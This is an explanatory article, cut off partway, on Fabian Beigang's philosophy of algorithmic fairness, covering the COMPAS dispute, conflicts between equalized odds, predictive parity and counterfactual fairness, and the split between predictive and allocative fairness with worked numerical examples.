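# Fabian Beigang and the philosophy of algorithmic fairness

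## Who is Fabian Beigang, and what problem does their research address?

Fabian Beigang is a philosopher who works on algorithmic fairness, the study of when a computer system that makes predictions or decisions about people treats them fairly. Their published work consists of a doctoral thesis and three journal articles, which appeared in 2022 and 2023. LSE Research Online, the repository of the London School of Economics and Political Science (LSE), lists Beigang as the sole author of all four. These works examine several formal tests of fairness, each plausible on its own, and the problem that a system which passes one test will usually fail another.

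### Career and publications

Beigang received their doctorate from LSE's Department of Philosophy, Logic and Scientific Method in 2023, with the thesis *Causal models and algorithmic fairness*. Christian List, Richard Bradley and Liam Kofi Bright supervised it. Beigang's first article cites Bradley's book on decision theory, a paper by List and Robert Goodin on whether majorities tend to find the right answer, and a manuscript by Daniel Malinsky and Bright on the causal effects of race. Bright's web page *Pre-PhD Instructor* lists Beigang as a former student working on the algorithmic use of causal modelling (mathematical models of what causes what).

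Beigang was on the programme of the Copenhagen Workshop on Algorithmic Fairness in November 2020 with a talk titled "Three Dimensions of Algorithmic Fairness". Their first article on the subject, *On the Advantages of Distinguishing Between Predictive and Allocative Fairness* (2022), argues that fair predictions and fair decisions are separate problems. It appeared in the journal *Minds and Machines* while Beigang was a PhD student, according to LSE's announcement of the article. "Yet Another Impossibility Theorem in Algorithmic Fairness", published in the same journal in 2023, proves that a causal test of fairness conflicts with two statistical ones. "Reconciling Algorithmic Fairness Criteria", published that year in *Philosophy and Public Affairs*, proposes removing an older conflict between fairness criteria by comparing only people with similar backgrounds.

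The articles correspond to the first, second and fourth chapters of the thesis. LSE's list has no separate article for the third chapter, which develops a new causal criterion, or the fifth, a case study of a widely used tool for predicting reoffending. In June 2026 PhilPeople, a directory of philosophers and their publications, listed the same four works and no later or co-authored ones.

According to LSE's *PhD Placement Record*, Beigang's first job after the doctorate was as a data scientist at Northumbria Healthcare NHS Foundation Trust, part of England's public health service, and they are now a senior data scientist there. Some descriptions mention a later research post at the Technical University of Munich (TUM), but LSE's record does not list it, and the post's unit, title and dates are undocumented.

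### The COMPAS dispute

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* describes a typical set-up in which a data scientist has records of whether people did something, such as repay a loan or reoffend after leaving prison, and uses them to build an algorithm that predicts whether new people will do the same. It is fairly well understood how to measure such an algorithm's accuracy, but not how to measure its fairness. A dispute over a tool used in American courts brought this problem to public attention.

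The tool, COMPAS, predicts whether a defendant will reoffend, and some US courts use it to support decisions on bail and sentencing. A wrong prediction can affect the amount of a defendant's bail or the prospect of early release. In 2016 Julia Angwin and three colleagues at the news organisation ProPublica compared the tool's predictions with defendants' later behaviour. Among people who did not reoffend, COMPAS had wrongly marked a much larger share of African-American than of white defendants as likely to reoffend. Among people who did reoffend, it had wrongly rated a much larger share of white than of African-American defendants as low risk. The journalists concluded that the tool was racially biased.

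Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, defended the tool using a different measure. Similar shares of the African-American and white defendants labeled high-risk went on to reoffend, so the label meant much the same thing for both groups. Anthony Flores, Kristin Bechtel and Christopher Lowenkamp also published a rejoinder to ProPublica that year. The debate shifted from COMPAS itself to whether unequal error rates show bias at all, or whether some other measure is the right one.

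Beigang dates the beginning of fair machine learning as a field to this episode, which is a little late, judging by their own article. Its table of popular criteria traces the measure Northpointe relied on to a 1966 study by T. Anne Cleary of whether a college admissions test was biased between Black and white students, and another criterion to a 2012 computer science paper. The COMPAS case set two of these measures against each other in public, over a tool already in use.

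### Three statistical criteria

Let A be a person's protected characteristic, a trait such as race, gender or religion because of which people should not be wrongfully disadvantaged. Let Y be the property the system tries to predict, with Y = 1 for someone who will reoffend and Y = 0 for someone who will not. Let Ŷ be the system's prediction, with Ŷ = 1 for "will reoffend". The base rate of a group is the share of its members who have the property, P(Y = 1 | A = a), where the bar means "given that". Each fairness criterion requires some probability to be the same for any two groups a and b.

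Statistical parity is the requirement that each group receive a given prediction at the same rate:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = b)

Under this condition, if COMPAS marks 40% of white defendants as high risk, it must also mark 40% of African-American defendants as high risk. The condition does not include the actual outcome Y, so a tool could meet it by choosing 40% of one group carefully and 40% of the other at random.

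Equalized odds is the requirement that false positive and false negative rates be equal across groups:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A = b), for y = 0 and for y = 1

For people who will not reoffend (y = 0), this criterion requires equal false positive rates, meaning equal rates of being wrongly marked as high risk. For people who will reoffend (y = 1), it requires equal rates of correct detection, and therefore equal false negative rates. ProPublica complained that COMPAS violated both parts of the criterion.

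Predictive parity is the requirement that people given the same prediction turn out to have the predicted property equally often in every group:

P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = ŷ, A = a) = P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = ŷ, A = b), for ŷ = 0 and for ŷ = 1

Northpointe appealed to this one, in particular to the part about high-risk predictions.

Equalized odds and predictive parity relate the same quantities in opposite directions and are easy to confuse. Equalized odds concerns how the tool labels people, given what they will go on to do. A defendant who will not reoffend has reason to care about it because it bears on their risk of being wrongly labelled high-risk. Predictive parity concerns how often people with a given label reoffend, which is what a judge reading a score needs to know. If a high-risk label meant a 60% chance of reoffending for one group and 30% for another, a judge who treated everyone with that label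 the same would be ignoring a difference in risk.

### Why the criteria conflict

Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved in 2016, and Alexandra Chouldechova in 2017, that no algorithm can meet both fairness criteria in ordinary circumstances. Erman, Furendal and Möller explain in *Algorithmic Fairness and Feasibility* that the criteria conflict when prediction is imperfect and base rates differ between groups.

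The reason is arithmetic. Take a group with base rate p. Write FPR for the false positive rate, FNR for the false negative rate, and PPV (positive predictive value) for the share of high-risk predictions that prove correct. Of the whole group, a fraction p × (1 − FNR) will reoffend and carry a high-risk label, and a fraction (1 − p) × FPR will not reoffend and carry one anyway. PPV is the correct labels divided by all the labels, so the ratio of wrong labels to correct ones must be (1 − PPV)/PPV. Setting the two expressions for that ratio equal and solving for the false positive rate gives

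FPR = [p/(1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × (1 − FNR)

If PPV and FNR are the same in two groups, the base rate p is the only term on the right-hand side that can vary, so groups with different base rates must have different false positive rates. For example, if PPV is 0.6 and FNR is 0.3 in both groups, a base rate of 0.5 gives a false positive rate of about 0.47, while a base rate of 0.3 gives 0.20.

With 3,000 people in each group, the group with the higher base rate includes 1,500 future reoffenders, and the tool labels 1,050 of them high-risk. For 60% of its high-risk labels to be correct, it must label 1,750 people high-risk in total, including 700 of the 1,500 who will not reoffend. The other group includes 900 future reoffenders, and the tool labels 630 of them high-risk. It labels 1,050 people high-risk in total, including 420 of the 2,100 who will not reoffend.

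Better prediction makes the disparity matter less but does not remove it. If PPV rises to 0.9 and FNR falls to 0.1, the two false positive rates fall to 0.10 and about 0.04. People in the group with the higher base rate still face a little over twice the risk of a false accusation, because the ratio of the two rates depends only on the base rates.

The example so far meets only the half of predictive parity that concerns high-risk labels. The table adds two more invented tools for the same two groups, one that fully satisfies predictive parity and one that satisfies equalized odds.

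| What the tool equalizes | Base rate | Labelled high risk | High-risk people who reoffend | Low-risk people who reoffend | False positive rate | False negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPV and FNR | 50% | 58% | 60% | 36% | 47% | 30% |
| PPV and FNR | 30% | 35% | 60% | 14% | 20% | 30% |
| Predictive parity in full | 50% | 75% | 60% | 20% | 60% | 10% |
| Predictive parity in full | 30% | 25% | 60% | 20% | 14% | 50% |
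| Equalized odds | 50% | 45% | 78% | 27% | 20% | 30% |
| Equalized odds | 30% | 35% | 60% | 14% | 20% | 30% |

The tool that fully satisfies predictive parity reproduces the pattern ProPublica found in COMPAS, with more people wrongly labeled high-risk in the group with the higher base rate and more missed reoffenders in the other. So a tool can show that pattern even when its labels mean the same thing for every group. This doesn't show that COMPAS is unbiased, since the figures here are made up and recorded reoffending depends partly on whom the police arrest, but it does mean that error rates alone cannot establish whether COMPAS is biased. The tool that satisfies equalized odds has equal error rates across groups, but its high-risk label is right 78% of the time in one group and 60% in the other. A judge who knew this would have a reason to read the label differently depending on the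 defendant's race.

None of the three tools satisfies statistical parity, which conflicts with both of the other criteria when the groups have different base rates. If a tool detects reoffenders at the same rate in both groups and wrongly labels non-reoffenders at the same rate in both, the group with the higher reoffending rate will be labelled more often, unless the tool labels reoffenders and non-reoffenders equally often and so predicts nothing. Predictive parity conflicts with statistical parity more directly. If equal shares of each group received each label, and each label meant the same risk in each group, the groups would have the same base rate, which they do not. Beigang credits Kleinberg and colleagues and Chouldechova with showing that any two of the three criteria are incompatible when Y is correlated with A. The core of those results is the conflict between equal error rates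 and equal predictive values, but the other two conflicts follow from the arithmetic above.

The conflict also extends beyond these measures. *The impossibility of “fairness”* (2017) proves from the basic axioms of probability and Bayes' theorem that many familiar statistical measures fall into three sets. It also proves that, unless a predictor is infallible or trivial, equalizing a measure from one set across groups guarantees that the groups will differ on the measures in the other two.

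A predictor that made no errors in any group would satisfy both equalized odds and predictive parity. But Ben Eidelson, a legal scholar who spoke at the same Copenhagen Workshop on Algorithmic Fairness as Beigang, raised a concern about predictive systems that grows with their accuracy. If past injustice has shaped who now has the property being predicted, a system that predicts it perfectly will reflect that injustice and may perpetuate it. On this view, unequal base rates themselves need explaining, and a predictor isn't fair just because it makes no errors.

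Others at the workshop looked for ways to accommodate the theorem. Kenneth Silver and Greg Faletto observed that the criteria are inconsistent only if each has to hold exactly, and suggested treating some or all of them as soft constraints, which a system may miss by a tolerable margin. How much this helps depends on how far apart the groups' base rates are. With base rates of 0.50 and 0.48, and equal predictive values and false negative rates, the formula above gives false positive rates of 0.47 and 0.43, a difference many people might accept. With base rates of 0.50 and 0.30, the gap in false positive rates is 27 percentage points, and someone still has to decide which criterion to relax and by how much. Michele Loi, Hoda Heidari and Anders Herlitz took a more philosophical approach, arguing that equal error rates and equal predictive values express two incompatible readings of a single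 principle of fair chances, and that the right reading depends on whether the decision or the actual outcome benefits or harms the people affected.

### The search for a single criterion

Beigang begins with the purpose of these formulas. Much of the research, they write in the 2022 article, addresses a demarcation problem, though rarely explicitly. The aim is to find one formal criterion that an algorithmic decision system satisfies if and only if using the system is morally permissible. Many researchers would say they are only looking for separate necessary conditions that might one day be jointly sufficient. Beigang grants that this may be so, but replies that influential papers present their criteria as definitions of fairness, and that a definition normally supplies both necessary and sufficient conditions.

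They hold that no existing fairness criterion succeeds, only partly because the statistical criteria conflict with one another. For every proposed criterion, critics can construct either a clearly acceptable system that violates it or a clearly objectionable one that meets it. Supporters tend to defend a criterion with a few cases in which it gives the right result, without showing that it rules out any particular moral wrong in general.

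The criteria also differ on whom a system can wrong. Statistical parity, equalized odds and predictive parity describe patterns across whole populations, so nobody can tell from one person's prediction whether a system satisfies them. Other criteria apply to individuals. In 2012, Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced "fairness through awareness", which requires similar outcomes for people with similar features. Counterfactual fairness, which Matt Kusner and colleagues proposed in 2017, requires that a person's prediction would have been the same had their protected characteristic been different. A defendant could in principle complain on their own behalf that a system violated counterfactual fairness, whatever happened to anyone else, while a complaint under equalized odds needs the records of thousands of people.

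A single criterion would therefore have to match our moral judgments in each case, explain why the statistical criteria conflict, and settle whether unfairness is done to individuals or to groups. Beigang thinks this is too much to ask of one formula, and that the best explanation of the failures is that people have used "algorithmic fairness" as a name for several different moral wrongs.

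## Why does Beigang judge predictions and decisions by different standards?

Beigang infers from the counterexamples, the conflicts between criteria and the split between individual and group tests that no single formula can settle whether an algorithmic decision is morally permissible. Such a formula covers only how a system gets from its input data to its output, but which moral norms apply may also depend on the stage of the process and on what the system is used to hand out. Beigang therefore treats a system's predictions and the decisions that follow from them as two separate problems, each with its own standard.

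Beigang's argument begins with non-moral properties. A prediction can be accurate, but it would be a category mistake to ask whether a decision is accurate. Only decisions have an expected utility, which is the average value of their possible results weighted by probability. Beigang argues that moral properties divide in the same way. Much of the literature blurs the distinction, probably because algorithmic decisions almost always come with a prediction. Beigang points out that the 2017 paper introducing counterfactual fairness uses the same symbol, Ŷ, for a predictor in one place and for the decision to give a loan in another.

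### The two-part model

Beigang's model covers systems in public or semi-public life, such as lending, hiring and criminal justice, that use predictions about individuals to recommend or make decisions about them. Each system consists of a predictive model and a decision function. The predictive model takes a person's input features and returns the probability that the person has some property. The decision function takes that probability, and sometimes the input features, and returns one option from a fixed list. Its designers build in a utility function, which scores how good or bad each possible outcome would be.

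A simplified lender shows the two parts at work. Its predictive model estimates the risk that an applicant will default:

risk of default = S(−0.05 × income + 1.5 × late payments)

Income is in thousands of dollars, and late payments count as 0 for none, 1 for some and 2 for many. S is the logistic function, S(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which converts any number into a value between 0 and 1. Alice earns $35,000 and has never paid late, so her risk is S(−1.75), or 14.8%. The decision function grants a loan to anyone whose risk is below 30%, so Alice gets one. An applicant with the same income and some late payments would have a risk of about 44%, so the lender would refuse.

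The lender could also refuse Alice without changing the prediction, by lowering the cut-off to 10%. In *On prediction-modelers and decision-makers*, Scantamburlo, Baumann and Heitz (2024) derive the cut-off that a profit-seeking bank would choose. If the bank gains α on a repaid loan, loses β on a default, and could earn γ by investing the money elsewhere, it should lend when the probability of repayment exceeds (β + γ)/(α + β). With γ at zero, a bank that gains $300 on a repaid loan and loses $700 on a default should require a 70% chance of repayment, which matches the 30% cut-off for default risk in Beigang's example. If the gain rises to $400, the bank can accept a default risk of up to 36%. Applicants with a risk between 30% and 36% would then get loans, although their predictions are the same.

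### Two hiring cases

Beigang derives the two standards from two criticisms people make of human decision-makers. The first is discrimination, which Beigang defines broadly as wrongfully disadvantaging someone because they belong to a salient social group. It can be unintentional, as when a decision rests on a stereotype or an emotional reaction to a group. The second is distributive injustice, which means distributing benefits or burdens in a way that violates the principle governing the good in question. Citing the political philosopher Michael Walzer, Beigang assumes that different goods fall under different principles, depending on their social meaning.

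In the first of two hiring cases, an employer compares a woman who has a relevant degree and an impressive career with a man who has neither. The employer thinks women are generally incapable of hard work and marks her down for her gender. Her record is so much stronger that she still comes out slightly ahead and gets the job. Beigang objects to the belief behind the decision but not to the outcome.

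The second case, which Beigang adapts from Ben Eidelson, reverses this. An employer knows that new staff are more productive if a parent has long worked at the company, because they learn its processes faster and get to know important colleagues. The employer therefore prefers such applicants, all else being equal. Non-Christian applicants are less likely to have a parent at the company, possibly because many are children of recent immigrants. The employer's belief is true, but the policy disproportionately excludes non-Christians who are just as talented and diligent. This is unjust under John Rawls's principle of equality of opportunity, which gives people of equal talent and diligence an equal chance at a job.

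A better estimate of profitability would not help the applicants in the second case, since the estimate is already right. The employer has to stop hiring on profitability alone. Beigang counts the choice of what to predict as part of the allocative problem, so correcting an unjust allocation can mean building a new predictive model, such as one that estimates talent instead of profitability.

### Predictive and allocative fairness

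The problem of predictive fairness is to find a formal criterion that a predictive model satisfies if and only if it is unbiased with respect to a given protected characteristic. Beigang understands bias as systematic deviation from the truth, so the criterion has to compare the predictions with the world. Equalized odds requires only a record of what people actually did for this comparison, while counterfactual fairness also requires a causal model.

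The problem of allocative fairness is to find two sets of properties for each good: F, the properties that must not correlate with the decision, and R, the properties that must. No property can belong to both. A decision function is allocatively fair if, assuming perfectly accurate predictions, its decisions would correlate sufficiently with everything in R and sufficiently little with everything in F. Strict gender parity in hiring puts gender in F and leaves R empty. Equality of opportunity puts talent and diligence in R, and tolerates some correlation between gender and being hired if that is the result. Assuming perfect accuracy separates the fairness of decisions from the fairness of predictions, because a decision function then can't fail the test because a bad model supplied its predictions.

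Beigang applies both tests to an invented system that recommends extra monitoring for people with a criminal past. Its model uses only a person's neighbourhood, and predicts a 0.2 probability of further crime in one area and 0.8 in the other. The system recommends monitoring above 0.7. In the data, two of the four white people and two of the four non-white people go on to commit a crime. Among those who do not, the average prediction is 0.2 for white people and 0.5 for non-white people, so the model violates equalized odds, which Beigang uses here as the criterion of bias. If we assume that monitoring should fall on people inclined to crime, the decision function passes its test, because with perfect predictions it would pick out every future offender and nobody else. The remedy is to improve the predictions for non-white people and keep the decision function unchanged.

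In a second example, a university admits applicants whose predicted chance of success is above 0.7. The model gives 0.8 to applicants with an A or B at school and 0.4 to the rest. Everyone who would succeed gets 0.8 and everyone who would fail gets 0.4, whether or not they have dyslexia, so the model satisfies equalized odds. But the university admits two of the four applicants without dyslexia and only one of the four with it. If dyslexia should not affect anyone's chances of admission, it belongs in F, and the decision function fails. Better predictions would not fix this, but Beigang suggests that a separate cut-off for applicants with dyslexia could make the system fair.

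That remedy does not quite work with Beigang's own numbers, because all three rejected applicants with dyslexia score 0.4, so a cut-off low enough to admit one would admit all three. The university could instead use school grades directly and admit only the one of the three with a C, which would equalize the rates. In the data, though, that applicant would not reach the grade average that counts as success, so a place might not help them much unless the university also changed its teaching or support.

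Neither example addresses the hardest question about bias, which is how to judge a tool like COMPAS that satisfies either predictive parity or equalized odds but not both. The monitoring model violates both criteria, and the admissions model satisfies both. Beigang takes no position on which notion of bias is correct, because they want the framework to be compatible with many moral theories. They also leave open how strong a correlation has to be to count, which traits deserve protection, and how to treat combinations of traits, such as being a woman of a particular ethnicity. They add that a fully general version would need conditional correlations to cover principles that allow a trait to affect a decision only through some other property. A critic can use the framework to identify which part of a system to examine, but needs a separate moral standard to judge it.

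### Explaining away the counterexamples

Beigang uses the distinction between predictions and decisions to explain why counterexamples to fairness criteria are so easy to construct. A critic can take a criterion that suits predictions and apply it to decisions, or the reverse. They can also take an allocative criterion that suits one good and apply it to another.

Moritz Hardt and colleagues objected to statistical parity because it could rule out even a perfect predictor. If members of one ethnic group default on loans slightly more often, a model that foresees every default will give the groups different rates of favourable predictions, which hardly seems discriminatory. Beigang replies that statistical parity is not a plausible test of predictions, because it doesn't take actual outcomes into account. He argues that it can at most limit how a lender turns accurate predictions into decisions.

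Sam Corbett-Davies and colleagues used the COMPAS data to study pretrial release. They found that imposing statistical parity on the decisions would lead to more violent crime by released defendants and to the detention of more people who would not have committed any. Beigang answers that this shows at most that legal punishment is not one of the goods to which statistical parity applies. But defendants awaiting trial have not been convicted, and Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error*, describes detention based on risk as pre-empting future crimes rather than punishing past ones. The choice of distributive principle may depend on whether pretrial detention counts as punishment or prevention, and Beigang's framework offers no way to decide.

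The third counterexample, from Paul Gölz and colleagues, concerns equalized odds. Suppose a university lends only to students who would repay. It gives loans to 3 of the 4 such students in one group and 9 of the 12 in another. One of the three borrowers in the first group then turns the loan down and goes elsewhere. That group's rate falls to 2 in 3, and the university could restore equality by taking a loan away from someone in the second group, which seems absurd. Beigang replies that equalized odds is more plausibly a test of the predictions about who will repay, which a student's departure does not change. They concede that someone could read it as a rule for allocating loans, in which case the counterexample stands.

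Judging predictions and decisions separately also removes some of the conflict among the statistical criteria. A lender could use predictions that satisfy equalized odds and then set a different cut-off for each group so that the loans satisfy statistical parity. Equalized odds and predictive parity still conflict, because both compare predictions with actual outcomes. Beigang's examples of predictive criteria include equalized odds and group-wise calibration, which is closely related to predictive parity. The distinction therefore does not resolve the central disagreement over COMPAS, and Beigang claims only that it resolves many of the paradoxes at least partially.

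Beigang also answers two objections. The first is that some researchers seek only necessary conditions of fairness. Beigang replies that these researchers would still have to say whether each condition applies to the prediction or to the decision, since the same system can meet a condition on one reading and fail it on the other.

The second objection is that the line between predicting and deciding is unclear. Epistemic utility theory, a branch of philosophy, uses the mathematics of decision-making to evaluate beliefs, and theorists of epistemic democracy hold that a collective choice can be correct or incorrect. Beigang answers that people do not choose their beliefs, and that forming a belief allocates no goods. A collective choice is correct if it is true that no better option was available, but making that choice is still different from predicting something. The framework requires only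 that people can tell when an algorithmic system is estimating something about a person and when it is allocating something.

### Can a prediction be unfair?

Kuppler, Kern and colleagues had already made a similar distinction in a 2021 preprint, *Distributive Justice and Fairness Metrics in Automated Decision-making*, which Beigang does not cite. In their main example, an employment agency gives training to jobseekers who are likely to be out of work in six months. They argue that if discrimination makes it harder for women to find work, the model's predictions should reflect this so that the agency can give women more help. A model adjusted to satisfy statistical parity would hide the difference. Kuppler and colleagues want predictions to describe the world as it is, including its injustice, and think the rule for distributing goods should correct that injustice.

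They are more definite than Beigang about what fair predictions require. They think everyone should face the same probability of error, whatever their sex, education or actual outcome. They reject equalized odds because it allows more errors about people who will stay unemployed than about people who will find work. Any model that meets their standard also satisfies equalized odds, so their standard also conflicts with predictive parity when base rates differ. With an error rate of 20% for everyone, a positive prediction would be right 80% of the time in a group with a base rate of 50%, and 63% in a group with a base rate of 30%.

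In *From fair predictions to just decisions* (2022), published six weeks before Beigang's article, Kuppler and colleagues reserve "fairness" for predictions and "justice" for allocations. A bank that lends to the applicants most likely to repay may be following a just principle, but it can still refuse a woman unfairly if its model systematically underestimates women's chances of repaying.

Scantamburlo and colleagues also distinguish predictions from decisions, but unlike Beigang, they think only the whole system, including its decision rule, can be fair or unfair. They reason that a prediction affects no one until someone acts on it. In their view, discrimination arises when judges use the COMPAS risk model's scores, not from the model itself. They would apply equalized odds to decisions, whereas Beigang treats it mainly as a test of predictions. They would have the model's builders supply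 reliable probabilities and show how risk is distributed within each group, and have decision-makers choose the fairness criterion and the cut-offs.

Beigang's first hiring case tests this disagreement well. The woman gets the job, so if fairness is about consequences, nothing unfair has happened to her. Beigang's definition of discrimination also requires a disadvantage, and Beigang says only that the employer's procedure could lead to a discriminatory decision. Scantamburlo and colleagues could agree with that, since the same employer would turn down a woman with a slightly weaker record. The two views differ only if a biased belief can wrong someone without affecting how anyone treats them. Some philosophers think it can, but Scantamburlo and colleagues set the question aside, and Beigang's argument doesn't depend on it.

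There is still a practical reason to assess predictions separately from decisions. In his notes *On the Site of Predictive Justice*, Seth Lazar observes that people want to justify a decision by pointing to the prediction that supported it. That justification is weak if the only test of the prediction is whether the decision turned out well.

The stakes of a decision are harder to account for in Beigang's framework. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of using COMPAS to offer people helpful services rather than to keep them in jail. A higher false positive rate for Black people seems unfair to them if a false positive means jail, and much less so if it means help. Beigang's predictive test gives the same result in both cases because it doesn't depend on what the prediction is used for. The allocative test does depend on the good being allocated, but it assumes perfect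 predictions, so there are no false positives to evaluate.

A system can therefore pass both tests and still spread its mistakes very unevenly. Suppose a court considers a model unbiased if it satisfies predictive parity, and detains everyone labelled high-risk by the invented tool in the earlier table, which fully satisfies that criterion. If the predictions were perfect, the court would detain only future reoffenders, so the decision function passes if detention should depend on reoffending. With the tool's actual predictions, the court detains 60% of the people who would not have reoffended in the group with the higher base rate, and 14% of such people in the other group. Beigang says that both kinds of fairness are necessary and that neither is sufficient on its own, but this case suggests that the two together are not sufficient either, at least when predictive parity is the test for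 bias.

In *Fair equality of chances for prediction-based decisions*, Loi, Herlitz and Heidari apply their principle of fair chances directly to decisions based on imperfect predictions. Their principle requires that people who are equal in the features that justify unequal outcomes have the same statistical prospects under the decision rule. If the feature that justifies detention is whether someone will reoffend, the court violates this principle, because people who would not reoffend face very different risks of detention depending on their group.

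Narayanan argues that even if ProPublica had found no racial disparity in COMPAS, it would remain an open question whether a state may lock people up for crimes they have not committed. Equal prospects would not remove this concern, because allocative fairness is about who should bear a burden, and a court could fully satisfy it while imposing a burden that nobody should bear.

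## Can a causal test of fairness be combined with the statistical ones?

Beigang's framework requires unbiased predictions but leaves open how to test for bias. Two candidate tests are equalized odds and predictive parity, but a tool ordinarily cannot satisfy both. Counterfactual fairness is a causal alternative that concerns how a prediction depends on a person's protected characteristic, not how often the prediction is right. Beigang's "Yet Another Impossibility Theorem in Algorithmic Fairness" shows that adopting this test does not always avoid conflict, because under certain conditions a counterfactually fair predictor must violate both statistical criteria.

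### How counterfactual fairness works

A causal model describes how some facts about a person bring about others. *Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017) uses a model made up of unobserved background variables, observed variables, and an equation for each observed variable that determines its value from its causes. A diagram of the model has an arrow from each cause to its effect.

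In one of their examples, a car insurer wants to predict accidents. Aggressiveness, which the insurer cannot observe, affects both accidents and whether someone owns a red car. Race also affects who owns a red car, because members of one race happen to prefer red, but it does not affect aggressiveness or accidents. An insurer that charges more for red cars will therefore charge that race more, although its members have no more accidents than anyone else.

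To work out what would have happened to a driver of another race, the insurer infers the driver's background variables from the evidence, changes the driver's race in the model, and recalculates everything that depends on race. Suppose that a driver's score for liking red cars equals their aggressiveness, plus 1 if they belong to the race that prefers red. A driver of that race with a score of 3 must have an aggressiveness of 2, and would have scored 2 had they belonged to another race. If the premium rises with the score, it fails the test, since the driver would have paid less had they belonged to another race. Subtracting the racial adjustment from the score gives 2 in both cases, so a premium based on that result passes. The insurer has to use race to avoid being unfair in this example, because deleting it from the data would leave the bias in place.

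Formally, a predictor Ŷ is counterfactually fair if, for a person with features x and protected characteristic a, and for every alternative a′ and possible prediction y,

P(Ŷ(A←a) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ(A←a′) = y | X = x, A = a)

The arrow means "set to". Both sides describe the same person, and only the protected characteristic and its effects differ. Kusner and colleagues prove that a predictor passes if it uses only variables that the protected characteristic does not affect, directly or indirectly.

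### The impossibility theorem

Beigang says the theorem in the thesis shows that counterfactual fairness, equalized odds and predictive parity are pairwise incompatible. This is stronger than saying that no predictor can satisfy all three, which already followed from the older conflict between the two statistical criteria. If every pair conflicts, a designer can satisfy only one of the criteria, and giving up predictive parity does not make the other two compatible.

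The theorem holds only under certain conditions, as the insurance example shows. In that example, neither aggressiveness nor accidents vary with race, so a predictor that uses only aggressiveness is counterfactually fair and has the same error rates and predictive values for every race.

Problems arise when the protected characteristic affects the outcome. An invented example shows how more simply than a general proof would. Suppose a tool predicts whether the police will rearrest someone, and the police watch group a more closely than group b. Out of every 100 people in each group, the police would rearrest 30 whichever group they belonged to, another 30 only if they belonged to group a, and the other 40 in neither case. The base rates of rearrest are therefore 0.6 in group a and 0.3 in group b.

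Suppose also that the tool's designers know which of these categories each person falls into. A cautious tool labels as high-risk only the 30 people whom the police would rearrest in either group. A broad tool also labels as high-risk the 30 whose rearrest depends on their group. Both tools are counterfactually fair, since nobody's label would change if they switched groups. A perfect tool, which predicts every rearrest correctly, is not counterfactually fair, because it would give the second 30 people a high-risk label in group a and a low-risk label in group b.

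| Tool | Group | Labelled high risk | High-risk people rearrested | Low-risk people rearrested | False positive rate | False negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | a | 30% | 100% | 43% | 0% | 50% |
| Cautious | b | 30% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Broad | a | 60% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Broad | b | 60% | 50% | 0% | 43% | 0% |
| Perfect | a | 60% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Perfect | b | 30% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

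The cautious and broad tools violate both equalized odds and predictive parity, while the perfect tool satisfies both. Perfect prediction therefore resolves the conflict between the two statistical criteria, but it cannot reconcile either of them with counterfactual fairness here, because perfect predictions have to reflect the effect of policing.

No other informative set of labels would help. Since the same kinds of people are equally common in both groups, any counterfactually fair tool must label the groups at equal rates, which is statistical parity. *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (2025) includes a proof of this step for a model of university admissions without confounding (no hidden common cause links the variables).

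Statistical parity conflicts with both of the other criteria when base rates differ. Adding equalized odds to statistical parity therefore leaves only tools whose labels carry no information about who will be rearrested. Predictive parity rules out even those tools, because it would require equal base rates, and the two rates are 0.6 and 0.3.

The theorem's conditions therefore have to exclude two cases. One is equal base rates, as in the insurance example. The other is an uninformative predictor, since a tool that labels everybody low-risk is counterfactually fair and satisfies equalized odds.

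Ruling these out is still not enough, because a variable can be associated with a protected characteristic without being an effect of it. Kusner and colleagues mention a mother's race, which is a cause of a person's own race. Suppose a tool labels defendants high-risk if their mother belonged to a certain race, which is true of two-thirds of group a and one-sixth of group b. If, in each group, 80% of the people with that label and 20% of the others reoffend, the base rates are again 0.6 and 0.3. The tool satisfies predictive parity in full. It is also counterfactually fair with respect to the defendant's own race, since changing the defendant's race would not change the mother's. Kusner and colleagues would object to the choice of protected characteristics, because they think that if race is protected, its causes usually should be too. If mother's race is protected, the tool fails their test.

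So a theorem like Beigang's must also restrict the causal model, or the choice of protected characteristics. Anthis and Veitch (2023), in *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness*, identify the causal diagrams in which counterfactual fairness is equivalent to particular statistical criteria, including predictive parity. Their results don't contradict Beigang's theorem, but they mean that anyone applying it to a real tool must first defend a causal model of how the protected characteristic relates to the outcome.

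### Which outcome should the tool predict?

Predictive parity can conflict with equal detection rates, which are one half of equalized odds, but Kusner and colleagues thought that counterfactual fairness made this conflict "irrelevant". If race affects who defaults on a loan, they argue, a lender should base its decisions on a substitute outcome that depends only on things race does not cause, rather than on default. Base rates for the substitute are equal across racial groups by construction, so the statistical criteria no longer have to conflict.

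This casts doubt on whether violating the statistical criteria matters, but it does not refute Beigang's theorem, which concerns the outcome the tool is supposed to predict. In the policing example, the extra rearrests in group a come from heavier surveillance. The broad tool has a false positive rate of 43% in group b only because the police left those people alone. It is hard to see why their lower risk of rearrest should count as a fact about them that a fair tool must reflect.

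The reply is weaker when the difference between groups is real and matters for the decision. If a disease is more common in one group, partly because of worse housing, a hospital would not help that group by predicting how ill its members would have been with better housing, because they need treatment for the illness they have. Kuppler and colleagues similarly argued that a job-training agency can address unemployed women's difficulties only if its model reflects those difficulties. Counterfactual fairness is most attractive when the recorded outcome is a product of discrimination and the prediction will be used to someone's disadvantage.

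### Counterfactual fairness is not statistical parity

The example illustrating the theorem was a case where counterfactual fairness leads to statistical parity (also called demographic parity). Rosenblatt and Witter went further in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity* (2023), arguing that the two criteria are essentially equivalent. If they were right, Beigang's theorem would add little to the known conflicts between statistical parity and the other two statistical criteria.

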